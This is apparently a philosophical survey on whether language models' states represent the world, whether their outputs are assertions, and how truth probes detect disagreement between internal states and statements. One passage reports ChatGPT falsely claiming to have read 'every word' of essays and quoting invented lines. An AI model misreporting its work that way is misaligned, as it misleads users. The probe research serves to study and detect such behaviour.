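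The objection is that the raters reward what they believe. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, post-training therefore redirects a model's states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. Arai and Tsugawa similarly hold that a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts the model with the frog, which goes hungry if its detector misfires, and concludes that the model gets its connection with the world from its raters.

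The strength of this objection depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers and are wrong about 50 of them because they share some common misconceptions. A model that always told the truth would get their approval 950 times, while one that repeated their opinions would get it every time. The misconceptions also appear in the model's training text, so it could learn to anticipate them, and training would then favour states that track opinion. But if the 50 mistakes were random slips, the model couldn't predict them from the questions, so no strategy could do better than telling the truth.

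In the second case, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing truth from opinion, so its history alone can't show which of them its states are about. Opinion directly causes the reward, but that isn't enough to show that the states are about opinion. If it were, a pupil whose teacher praises her for saying that Paris is the capital of France would have a belief about her teacher's opinions. Her belief can be about Paris even if the world never corrects her, for example by her traveling to the wrong city. Most people have beliefs about enriched uranium, though they will never do anything that depends on its properties.

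The case that a model's states are about the world is stronger where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also train models to write programs by running the programs and rewarding the ones that pass a set of tests. A program that crashes gets no reward, even if every programmer would have expected it to work. But this training involves facts about computers, and it does little to connect a latitude score with latitude. On questions about history or geography, where raters rely on what they have read, it remains an open question whether the states track the truth or what people believe.

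Basing content on history also has the strange consequence that two identical models can differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. (The name comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person created by lightning in a swamp.) Both models would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would have the same result in both. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states would be about anything, because nothing selected Swamp LLM's states. A short period of training could begin to give those states content. If this is right, researchers can't determine what a state is about by examining the finished model alone, and also need to know how it was trained.

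### What the whole model represents

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, approaches the problem from the philosophy of science, and asks what a language model is a model of. He considers three kinds of answer:

- **Similarity.** A model represents what it resembles in the relevant respects. But an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon.
- **The user's intentions.** A model represents whatever its user takes it to represent. But someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and has not turned it into a bad map of Brussels.
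- **Norms of use.** A model represents what its makers or an established practice license people to use it for. A map of Lisbon then remains about Lisbon even if it is inaccurate or in the wrong hands.

Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct. They remove duplicate passages and pages with offensive words, and may keep other pages only if they resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. After post-training, the model represents what an acceptable text would look like. Most of the texts it produces are fictitious examples of the class, so on his view talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction.

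This is plausible as an account of the whole model, but it doesn't settle what the states inside it are about. A variable in a weather service's program could represent air pressure even if the program's purpose is to produce acceptable forecasts. Ruyant's conclusion is therefore compatible with a latitude score being about either latitude or text.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a single network can contain several kinds of vehicle. He distinguishes what a model stores in its weights from what its activations carry during a run. Some vehicles work like arbitrary names, such as the number that stands for a token, which needn't resemble anything about the word. Others are directions in activation space or distances between activations. On this view, there may be no single answer to whether a model's states are about text or about the world. One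 direction could represent the end of a line of text and another the position of a city, each with its own history of use.

The content of a tracking state may not match human categories either. In a 2026 restatement of their position, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track features that are useful for prediction or reward but that people have no concept of. If so, "latitude", "text" and "belief" could all be approximate labels for something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which system has the content when a language model is one part of a larger system with memory and tools.

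### When a match of structure is enough

So far, the candidates for content have come from what single states vary with. A map represents differently. No single dot on it looks like Lyon, but the distances between the dots match the distances between the cities. Formally, a set of internal states with a relation R corresponds in structure to a set of things with a relation S if there is a mapping f such that

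R(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) holds if and only if S(f(x<sub>1</sub>), f(x<sub>2</sub>)) holds.

R and S can be very different relations, such as "has a higher score than" and "lies north of". Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. Mallory used to also require that no two vehicles stand for the same thing, but now accepts Corey Maley's objection that a system of representation can contain duplicates.

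Some researchers hope that matches of this kind can give text-only models content about the world without direct causal contact. Williams describes several, including Gurnee and Tegmark's results for places and dates. He also discusses a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared BERT and two similar models with a standard map of colours, on which colours that look alike are close together. The arrangement of the models' activations for colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" had a modest but statistically significant similarity to the map.

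However, correspondences are very easy to find. Suppose a model computes an activation of 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 cities, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. For any list of 1,000 target values y<sub>i</sub>, there is then a direction w with

w · a<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>

for every city. One direction will match the cities' latitudes perfectly, and another will match the number of letters in their mayors' surnames. If every such match were a representation, the model would represent anything that anyone could list. Testing a direction on further cities exposes most of these coincidences, but it can't show that the match has any role in the model.

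Philosophers who base content on structure therefore require the system to exploit the match. The system must use a component that resembles something relevant to its task, and its success must depend on how close the resemblance is. Williams's example is the rat's place cells, brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In some models of how rats plan, the brain runs through this network of cells in advance to find the shortest route to a goal. If the links between the cells didn't match the layout of the place, the rat would choose worse routes.

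Mallory adds that a relation between vehicles can represent something only if the system performs some operation on the relation itself. Attention heads can do this because they compare vectors with one another. He thinks older networks, which compressed everything they had read into a single vector, had no such operation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve of character counts, which attention heads compare with the width of the line, seems to be a clear example of a relation used this way. But the correspondence the heads exploit is with text, not with anything outside it.

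Williams warns that a model's states may match the structure of the outside world only indirectly, because they match the structure of text, which in turn matches the world. This explanation is less obvious than coincidence. For example, if people often mention red and green together when they write about traffic lights, the two colours will be closer in text than they are in appearance. If the model's performance depended on keeping "red" and "green" close together, that would be evidence that it exploits the structure of text. Better performance when their distance matched how different the colours look would be evidence that it exploits the structure of colour.

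A similar experiment could test the model's map. Researchers could ask a model to plan a route through several cities, then shift the activation for one of them as if the city had moved. The model exploits the layout if it switches to a route that would be better had the city really moved. Patel and Pavlick have some behavioural evidence of this kind. They drew small grids out of text characters and taught GPT-3 a few words for directions on them. The model could then apply related words correctly, even after they rotated the whole grid. This suggests it used relations between the directions, though the grids were made of text.

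Williams concludes that models trained only on text may well have representations of the world, but that finding a correspondence doesn't establish that they do. We still have to say what task the model performs. A latitude score that repeats the old survey's mistake helps the model predict documents about the village, but hurts if the task is to tell people where the village is. The appeal to structure therefore leads back to the dispute about post-training, because we still need to know whether training has given the model a task it can fail by getting the world wrong.

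### The octopus and the sensorigraph

Many people object that a text-only model has never seen anything. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He considers this an important criticism and agrees that a being without senses would be significantly limited in what it could think about. But the argument concerns thought, and representing something may take much less than thinking about it.

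In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller supported the idea with a story. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the speakers itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to mean anything by "coconut". Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away if the speaker asked how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the speakers may never notice the change.

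The story leaves out the information needed to apply most theories of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we don't know whether the octopus has an internal state for the catapult that affects its predictions, or whether any optimisation process led it to track catapults. They therefore think it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult.

We can fill in the missing history in different ways. If the octopus learned only by predicting the next signal, it is like a model after pre-training. Suppose instead that the speaker builds the coconut catapults the octopus describes and stops replying whenever one fails. The octopus wants the conversation to continue, so over the years it keeps only the habits of thought that lead to working catapults. It still hasn't seen a coconut, but coconuts now affect which of its internal states survive. For a teleosemanticist, that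 could be enough for some of those states to be about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a thought experiment in the opposite direction. They imagine a "sensorigraph" dataset, which records people's sensory and motor signals in daily life. A model learns to predict these sequences as a language model predicts text. It has far more information about the world than any text could provide, and its words are closely connected with sights, sounds and movements. But it never interacts with any of the things that produced the signals. Training checks its predictions only against the recording, just as pre-training checks a language model's predictions only against documents. Rich sensory data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's states refer to the world.

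On this view, having senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to real systems. They consider CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, a poor candidate for reference because nothing in its training rewarded it for being right about the world beyond those pairs. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. The model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

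Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to count images as sensory grounding, since many models now process pictures and words in one shared space. They use this to show that the demand for senses is a fragile objection to language models, because developers can meet it by adding a camera. The sensorigraph suggests that meeting the demand would not settle the matter.

Newer robot models combine vision, language and movement in a single network, and their developers train them on movements that achieve a goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can give the network's states functions tied to physical success, in addition to any they inherit from training on text. When such a robot learns from its own attempts, people's opinions matter much less, because a robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to grasp it even if everyone who has written about the cup made the same mistake.

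## Whether a language model's sentences are assertions

Suppose a city has closed a bridge, and four machines produce the sentence "The bridge is closed". The first is a roadside display that a sensor switches on whenever the barrier is down. The second is a base model, which has had no post-training and prints the sentence as the next line of a news story. The third is a chatbot with no access to current information, answering a driver who wants to cross. The fourth is an agent, a language model that can run other programs. Before answering the same driver, it fetches a traffic feed that lists the bridge as closed.

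The display and the agent track the bridge, and the other two don't, but it doesn't follow that only the display and the agent are making claims about it. We need to ask separately whether the words refer to anything, whether the sentence has a meaning, and whether producing it was an assertion. For example, an actor who speaks the line on stage uses meaningful words without asserting anything.

### Borrowed reference

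People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this point to answer the doubt that a text-only model's word "bridge" refers to bridges, given that the model has never encountered one. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, his text is false, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. If it referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the text would be true.

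If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the trail wouldn't be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke got the word from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and the ants didn't. In a similar example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when she says "elm", partly because she defers to people who can.

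The strings in a training corpus have histories of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen hold that these histories can fix what the strings refer to, even if the model has no access to them. This undermines a popular argument that models receive only strings of symbols, and that strings alone can't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model continues the history in the right way, as a member of a speech community does. They find it plausible that models do, because models use words and interact in apparently ordinary ways.

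The argument is weakest on what it takes to continue such a history. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) describes a view derived from David Kaplan, on which a speaker has to repeat the word intentionally. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this requirement, on which the speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs about the thing, and Luke's case is a counterexample to it. They find a less demanding requirement more plausible, so the dispute is partly about whether a model can have even the intention this requires, or whether something other than intention could continue the history.

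Borrowed reference requires very little tracking, since Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. But it doesn't fully explain the bridge sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen's main examples are names and words for natural kinds, while "the bridge" has to pick out one particular bridge. The display's location settles which bridge is meant, and the driver's question can settle it for the chatbot and the agent. The base model's news story may not be about any actual bridge.

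### Whether the sentence has a meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Their first examples are ambiguous sentences. In one, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

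"The bridge is closed" is similarly ambiguous if the bridge is a drawbridge. A driver would take it to mean that cars can't cross, but someone on a boat might take it to mean that the span is down and cars can cross.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and conventions vary between communities. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the speaker's intention is needed to determine which conventions govern her words on a given occasion, so if a model has no such intentions, no convention applies to its sentences.

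Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaning requires them. They imagine a doctor who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor means that Mary should have it at six. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and it is already five, because the doctor's watch stopped at four. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at seven can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The nurse could recover the sentence's meaning, although it wasn't what the doctor had in mind.

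Stone and Stojnić's theory can also explain Sita's case, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. On their view, which word a person produces depends on which item in her mental vocabulary was selected. Sita intended the word for the animal, and that was also the word selected, so her case can't show whether selection or intention matters. Slips of the tongue are more informative. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has produced the word "bat" without intending to.

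Stone and Stojnić therefore require conventional words with a suitable causal history, used in a way that fits the conversation. They think language models can meet these conditions. For example, training separates a model's activations for "racket" when it appears near words like "serve" from its activations for "racket" in other contexts, which gives the model something like two separate words. On this view, a model's internal states can affect what its sentence means, but those states track how people use the word and needn't track anything about rackets or bridges.

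Another way to defend the claim that chatbots' sentences have meaning is to credit chatbots with intentions. Stone and Stojnić attribute this view to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be, given how chatbots work.

One advantage of granting that chatbots' outputs have meaning is that we can then criticise them. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, and quoted lines that weren't in them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain why such outputs seem meaningful, and they allow that people can gain knowledge from them. But it's hard to say what was wrong with ChatGPT's reply without treating it as a false sentence. Stone and Stojnić have the stronger case here,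 and it doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT itself meant anything.

### What an assertion adds to a meaningful sentence

A sentence can be meaningful and true without anyone asserting it. Someone who says "If the bridge is closed, we'll take the ferry" hasn't claimed that the bridge is closed. Philosophers, following Gottlob Frege, say that the clause about the bridge lacks assertoric force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* considers the proposal that to assert something is to present it as true, and objects that this explains little. An old label on a bottle also presents the contents as being a certain way, even if nobody vouches for the label any more.

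Accounts of assertion differ over what vouching for a claim involves. For Brandom, a speaker who vouches for a claim commits herself to justifying it if asked. If she tells a driver that a bridge is closed, she also gives him permission to rely on her, and owes him an explanation if he takes a long detour for nothing.

A second approach says that the purpose of assertion is to transmit knowledge, which seems to support the view that machines can make assertions. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) quotes an argument that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer makes it, because passengers learn the same thing either way.

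Almotahari replies that people normally transmit knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what her listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. He argues that in a joint activity this respect has to be mutual, because someone who benefits from it without returning it is "mooching". But people don't owe language models this respect, so the models can't have it themselves. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech, and so of assertion.

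It is doubtful that we can infer which dispositions models have from what people owe them. A model could reliably give weight to the driver's goal, and people might still owe it nothing because nothing they do matters to it. Almotahari answers that a disposition for which people owed nothing wouldn't have the significance of respect. If so, whether a model can assert depends less on how it conveys information than on whether people can treat it well or badly.

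### Butlin and Viebahn's argument

A third approach makes this condition explicit. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements, which lead to the following argument:

1. An entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions.
2. It can make assertions only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it.
3. Language models with only pre-training don't meet the first requirement.
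4. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness", may meet the first requirement but don't meet the second.
5. Therefore, neither kind of model can make assertions.

An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. The first premise excludes the base model because its outputs may only be supposed to be statistically probable. A base model that is given the opening of a news story and invents a plausible ending is working as it should, but a chatbot whose developers trained it to answer correctly has failed if it does the same.

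The second premise comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn understand it, requires that other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training makes some models sensitive to human judgements of their credibility. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third condition, because there is little reason to believe that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

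They defend this condition by imagining a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility, and it responds to their reports, but it still doesn't seem to make assertions, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it.

The example is persuasive about thermometers, but thermometers lack much else besides interests, such as the ability to explain a reading or respond to an objection. Williams and Bayne also observe that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. If the condition is strict, a three-year-old who announces that the bridge is closed may not have asserted it either.

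The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a simpler reason for wanting something like sanction, which is that people should stake some reputation on the claims they publicly assert. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different responses if different processes produced them.

### Later training, memory and agents

Further training can strengthen the case that a model's outputs have descriptive functions, especially if the reward depends on checks that don't rely on anyone's opinion. It gives less support to the second premise. Training changes a model after errors, as recalibration changes the thermometer, but a change isn't bad for the model unless the model has something to lose.

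A model's design may also give its sentences a descriptive function more directly. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that what a model's names refer to depends on its programmers' intentions, and that the programmers design the model to answer queries with true sentences. If design is enough, a chatbot's answer about the bridge is supposed to be true even if training did little to make it so. But the argument doesn't obviously cover a base model whose developers intend it only to continue text.

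The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually aren't the people who later use it. But if a chatbot with memory records a mistake that a user caught, and afterwards checks before answering that user, it is sensitive to its credibility with that person. This is closer to an ordinary relationship between speakers, though a thermometer could keep a record of complaints too.

An agent with a traffic feed has live answerability to the bridge, since a change in the bridge's status can change the agent's answer. Developers can also build in rules about when the agent may report something. *SayWhen* (2026) describes such rules for a system that starts speaking before the user has finished. The system may say that it is looking something up once it has recognised the task and the target, but it may report a fact only once the value is available. This rule resembles the norm that a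 speaker should have grounds for what she asserts. But the program enforces the rule by blocking the sentence, so nobody has to hold the system to it.

The third condition for sanction is harder to assess for agents. An agent might run for months with the goal of reducing traffic jams, and succeed only if drivers follow its advice. If drivers stop trusting it, it will fail. Whether this is bad *for the agent* depends on whether pursuing a goal in this way amounts to caring about the outcome. Butlin and Viebahn don't give a full account of interests, so their argument doesn't settle the case. Someone who firmly believes that interests require consciousness would exclude the agent unless it was conscious. But companies aren't conscious, and people still hold them to their statements and punish them by taking their business elsewhere.

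### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to look for a yes-or-no answer to whether a language model's sentences are assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, and she has a limited grasp of what others know and of the norms of assertion. They call this proto-assertion, and compare it to a child's first hesitant steps toward walking.

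Williams and Bayne give three reasons for counting chatbots as proto-asserters. Some chatbots' outputs have the function of being informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between modes, such as stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, which is why people don't object to a false sentence in a story. And they usually defend, explain or retract what they have said when a user challenges them. The thermometer with the button doesn't respond to challenges in any of these ways, so Williams and Bayne can deny that it is a proto-asserter.

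Williams and Bayne add that chatbots may have partial versions of the mental states that assertion seems to require. For example, they suggest that "function vectors", internal states that can trigger tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital, play part of the role of intentions. They also think that models may implicitly encode the norms of assertion, since the models' behaviour mostly conforms to those norms.

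*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests that last suggestion with sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which can be true but are absurd to assert. This is Moore's paradox, and the usual explanation is that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet.

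Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, and most recognised both facts. The reading context raised their acceptance of the odd sentence by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the effect wasn't just a general increase in acceptance.

The researchers then described a speaker whose evidence shows that a claim is true but who believes it is false. When asked what they would say in her position, the models chose to deny the claim. Yet when asked who could have said the paradoxical sentence, they included her. The models' written reasoning often recalled the paradox as a known rule, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

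This is some evidence against the view that the models implicitly grasp the norm, but it doesn't refute the idea of proto-assertion, which requires only a partial grasp. People also follow norms that they apply inconsistently in unusual cases. A more general problem is that "proto-assertion" covers very different combinations of abilities. Chatbots are much better than toddlers at defending a claim, while toddlers may be better candidates for having interests. We could know that both are proto-asserters and still not know how far we may rely on either, or whom to blame for a mistake.

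### Proxy assertion

Perhaps somebody else asserts something through the machine, which asserts nothing itself. In an example from Philip Nickel that Williams and Bayne discuss, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for what she says.

This works well for the display. The road authority chose the words and when they appear, so it is natural to say that the authority is telling drivers that the bridge is closed. If the sensor jams, the authority has made a false statement. It can also work when an organisation endorses a system's outputs in advance, as in Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example of an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department.

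For a general-purpose chatbot, it's much less clear who the asserter would be. Nobody at the company decided that it should produce this sentence about this bridge, and a company that tells users to check its chatbot's answers has hardly endorsed them all. Williams and Bayne raise a further problem, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy that only reads out a script is a conduit, and chatbots do more than that. But if the proxy is free to interpret what its principal thinks, it is making its own assertions about the principal's views, so it has to meet the requirements for assertion itself.

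Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies can't take over the responsibility completely, because commitments in speech hold between particular speakers. When the driver objects to the chatbot's answer, he addresses the chatbot, and it answers. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we must broaden our notion of responsibility. This seems right about the conversation, but it matters less for compensation. A company can pay for a misleading answer without having asserted it, just as it can pay for damage caused by a faulty machine.

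### Fictionalism

Mallory holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, and that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a prop in this game, like a banana that an actor uses as a dagger. The actor can use the banana this way even though nobody grew it to be a dagger, so the lack of intentions behind a chatbot's sentences doesn't stop people from using them in the game. The view also explains how people can talk to a chatbot without being deluded about it. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the early chatbot ELIZA, but she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

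Mallory answers the objection that the driver wants to know about a real bridge by arguing that make-believe can convey facts. If we pretend that Italy is a boot, we can tell someone where to find the town of Crotone by saying it is on the arch. This works because Italy, the prop in this game, really is shaped like a boot. The agent's output can be useful in the same way because it depends on the feed. The chatbot's output can be an equally good prop, but it is a poor source of information about the bridge.

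Fictionalism is attractive for companion chatbots, whose users may well be pretending. It is less convincing when the driver asks about the bridge, since he seems to be using the chatbot as he would use a search engine or a traffic news phone line. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account also leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator as speakers, and only makes the chatbot a better prop. If Stone and Stojnić are right that the sentence has its ordinary meaning, make-believe isn't needed to supply one, though it might still explain why people treat the chatbot as a speaker.

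### Inferentialist readings

A lack of intentions is less of a problem for Leighton and others who explain meaning by inference. Leighton points out that if someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", without meaning to tell anyone, a passer-by can still read the note and take an umbrella. On his view, models can likewise take part in linguistic practice without intentions, though they don't own their commitments.

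Arai and Tsugawa go further and propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the human ratings in post-training. This theory doesn't fit the bridge example well. A bridge can close before anyone has agreed that it is closed, and the driver wants to know whether he can cross, regardless of what the raters would have said.

Others use similar ideas against models. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* draws on Brandom to argue that a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, so debates about reference leave the problem of factuality mostly unsolved. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* applies the theory of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that chatbots are not proper communicative agents because they adapt to what users write but don't reflect on norms and change what they do as a result. Leighton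 could accept most of this. The disagreement is largely about whether a speaker only has to adjust to a challenge or also has to recognise it as a reason.

### The four bridge sentences

Applied to the four machines, the main views give these verdicts on whether anyone asserted that the bridge is closed:

| View | Display | Base model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | No, nobody can sanction it | No, it fails both requirements | No, nobody can sanction it | No, unless it has interests |
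| Almotahari | No | No | No | No |
| Williams and Bayne | No | Doubtful | Proto-assertion | Proto-assertion |
| Proxy assertion | Yes, by the road authority | No | Only if someone endorses its answers | Only if someone endorses its answers |
| Mallory | Its designers' message | Only in make-believe | Only in make-believe | Only in make-believe |
| Leighton | No | Takes part, without ownership | Takes part, without ownership | Takes part, without ownership |

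We can find out which verdicts depend on tracking by changing only the tracking. Suppose the display's sensor jams and the agent's feed stops updating. Neither machine now tracks the bridge, but every entry in the table stays the same, because the display is still supposed to follow the barrier, the authority still stands behind it, and the agent can still defend its answer. Now suppose the chatbot's guesses about bridges turn out to be right 99% of the time. As with Brandom's parrot, this accuracy doesn't turn its responses into claims, because it gives nobody a new way to sanction the chatbot and doesn't make the company endorse its answers.

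In some of the views, tracking matters more indirectly, because it can help explain how an output came to have a descriptive function. Engineers wired the display to the barrier because the barrier's position shows whether the road is open, and training can favour a model's states because they lead to correct answers. If a machine had no such history, and no designer's intention took its place, it would not count as making assertions under Butlin and Viebahn's first premise. Tracking also gives a company a reason to endorse a system's answers, though the company could recklessly endorse them without it.

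The largest difference is in what supports the sentence. If the driver asks "How do you know?", the agent can cite the feed and the time of its last update. The chatbot has nothing comparable to cite, even if it happens to be right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge the model doesn't have. This accurately describes how the sentence misleads a user. But a lack of grounds is a fault in an assertion only if the model made one, and the lack of a calendar doesn't show that it did.

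A person can also assert something without tracking whether it is true. Someone who has heard a rumour and tells the driver "The bridge is closed" asserts it, even though she would have said the same if the bridge were open. The driver can blame her for the detour in a way that he can't blame the display, which was tracking the barrier.

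## When a model's internal states and its statements disagree about truth

When a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the sentence alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the right information or had it and produced something else. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with truth probes, classifiers that separate true statements from false ones using the activations they produce in the model. If a probe scores the chatbot's sentence as false, that is some reason to doubt that the model was simply mistaken. The strength of this evidence depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

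### Building a truth probe

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected simple statements about six topics, including cities and animals, and labelled each one true or false. They ran the statements through a language model, saved the activation for the last token of each, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations. Probes of this kind were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that a linear probe was enough, and that a probe trained on one topic often worked on others. When they shifted activations along the probe's direction, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

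A linear truth probe is a linear classifier with two categories, true and false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a typical probe and calls its weight vector the "truth direction". The probe gives a statement a probability of truth above one half if the statement's activation lies further along this direction than the average activation in the training set.

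A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The researchers make pairs, for example by answering the same question "yes" in one version, x<sup>+</sup>, and "no" in the other, x<sup>−</sup>. They then train a probe p to minimise the average of

(p(x<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − p(x<sup>−</sup>)))<sup>2</sup> + min(p(x<sup>+</sup>), p(x<sup>−</sup>))<sup>2</sup>.

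The first term is small when the two scores add up to about one. The second is small when at least one score is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could give 0.5 to everything and have zero loss.

A probe could also do well just by detecting whether the answer was "yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". Researchers still need further information to tell which end of the scale means true, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9.

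### Features that coincide with truth

Researchers have to be sure whether a statement is true before they label it, so they use settled facts. But settled facts are also widely believed, easy to check online, and likely to be said by a well-informed speaker. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a probe could detect any of these features instead of truth and still match the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein raised the same objection in an earlier paper, after testing the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues.

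Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. Scoring statements by whether most people believe them therefore gives consistent and confident scores to a statement and its negation, and the loss is as low as when scoring them by whether they are true.

Whether a probe detects truth or common opinion matters most on unsettled questions, where a truth probe would be most useful. If nobody knows whether most people benefit from multivitamins, a probe for common opinion will show only what people commonly believe, and its accuracy on settled facts won't have revealed this limitation. To find out what a probe detects, researchers need to test it on statements for which truth differs from features like common opinion.

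### Negation and new tasks

Adding the word "not" is the simplest way to separate them. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues show where in a model this happens. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without "not", but they rated nearly every false negated statement as more likely to be true than every true one. The probes would produce this pattern if they detected whether the city and country belong together, since Paris and France do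 in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

So an early-layer probe for truth can be almost perfect on its own test set while detecting something other than truth. Even then, the activations may still contain information about truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements and found that these did as well as probes trained on the original statements. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore seems to come from what their probes had learned, and better training data can correct it.

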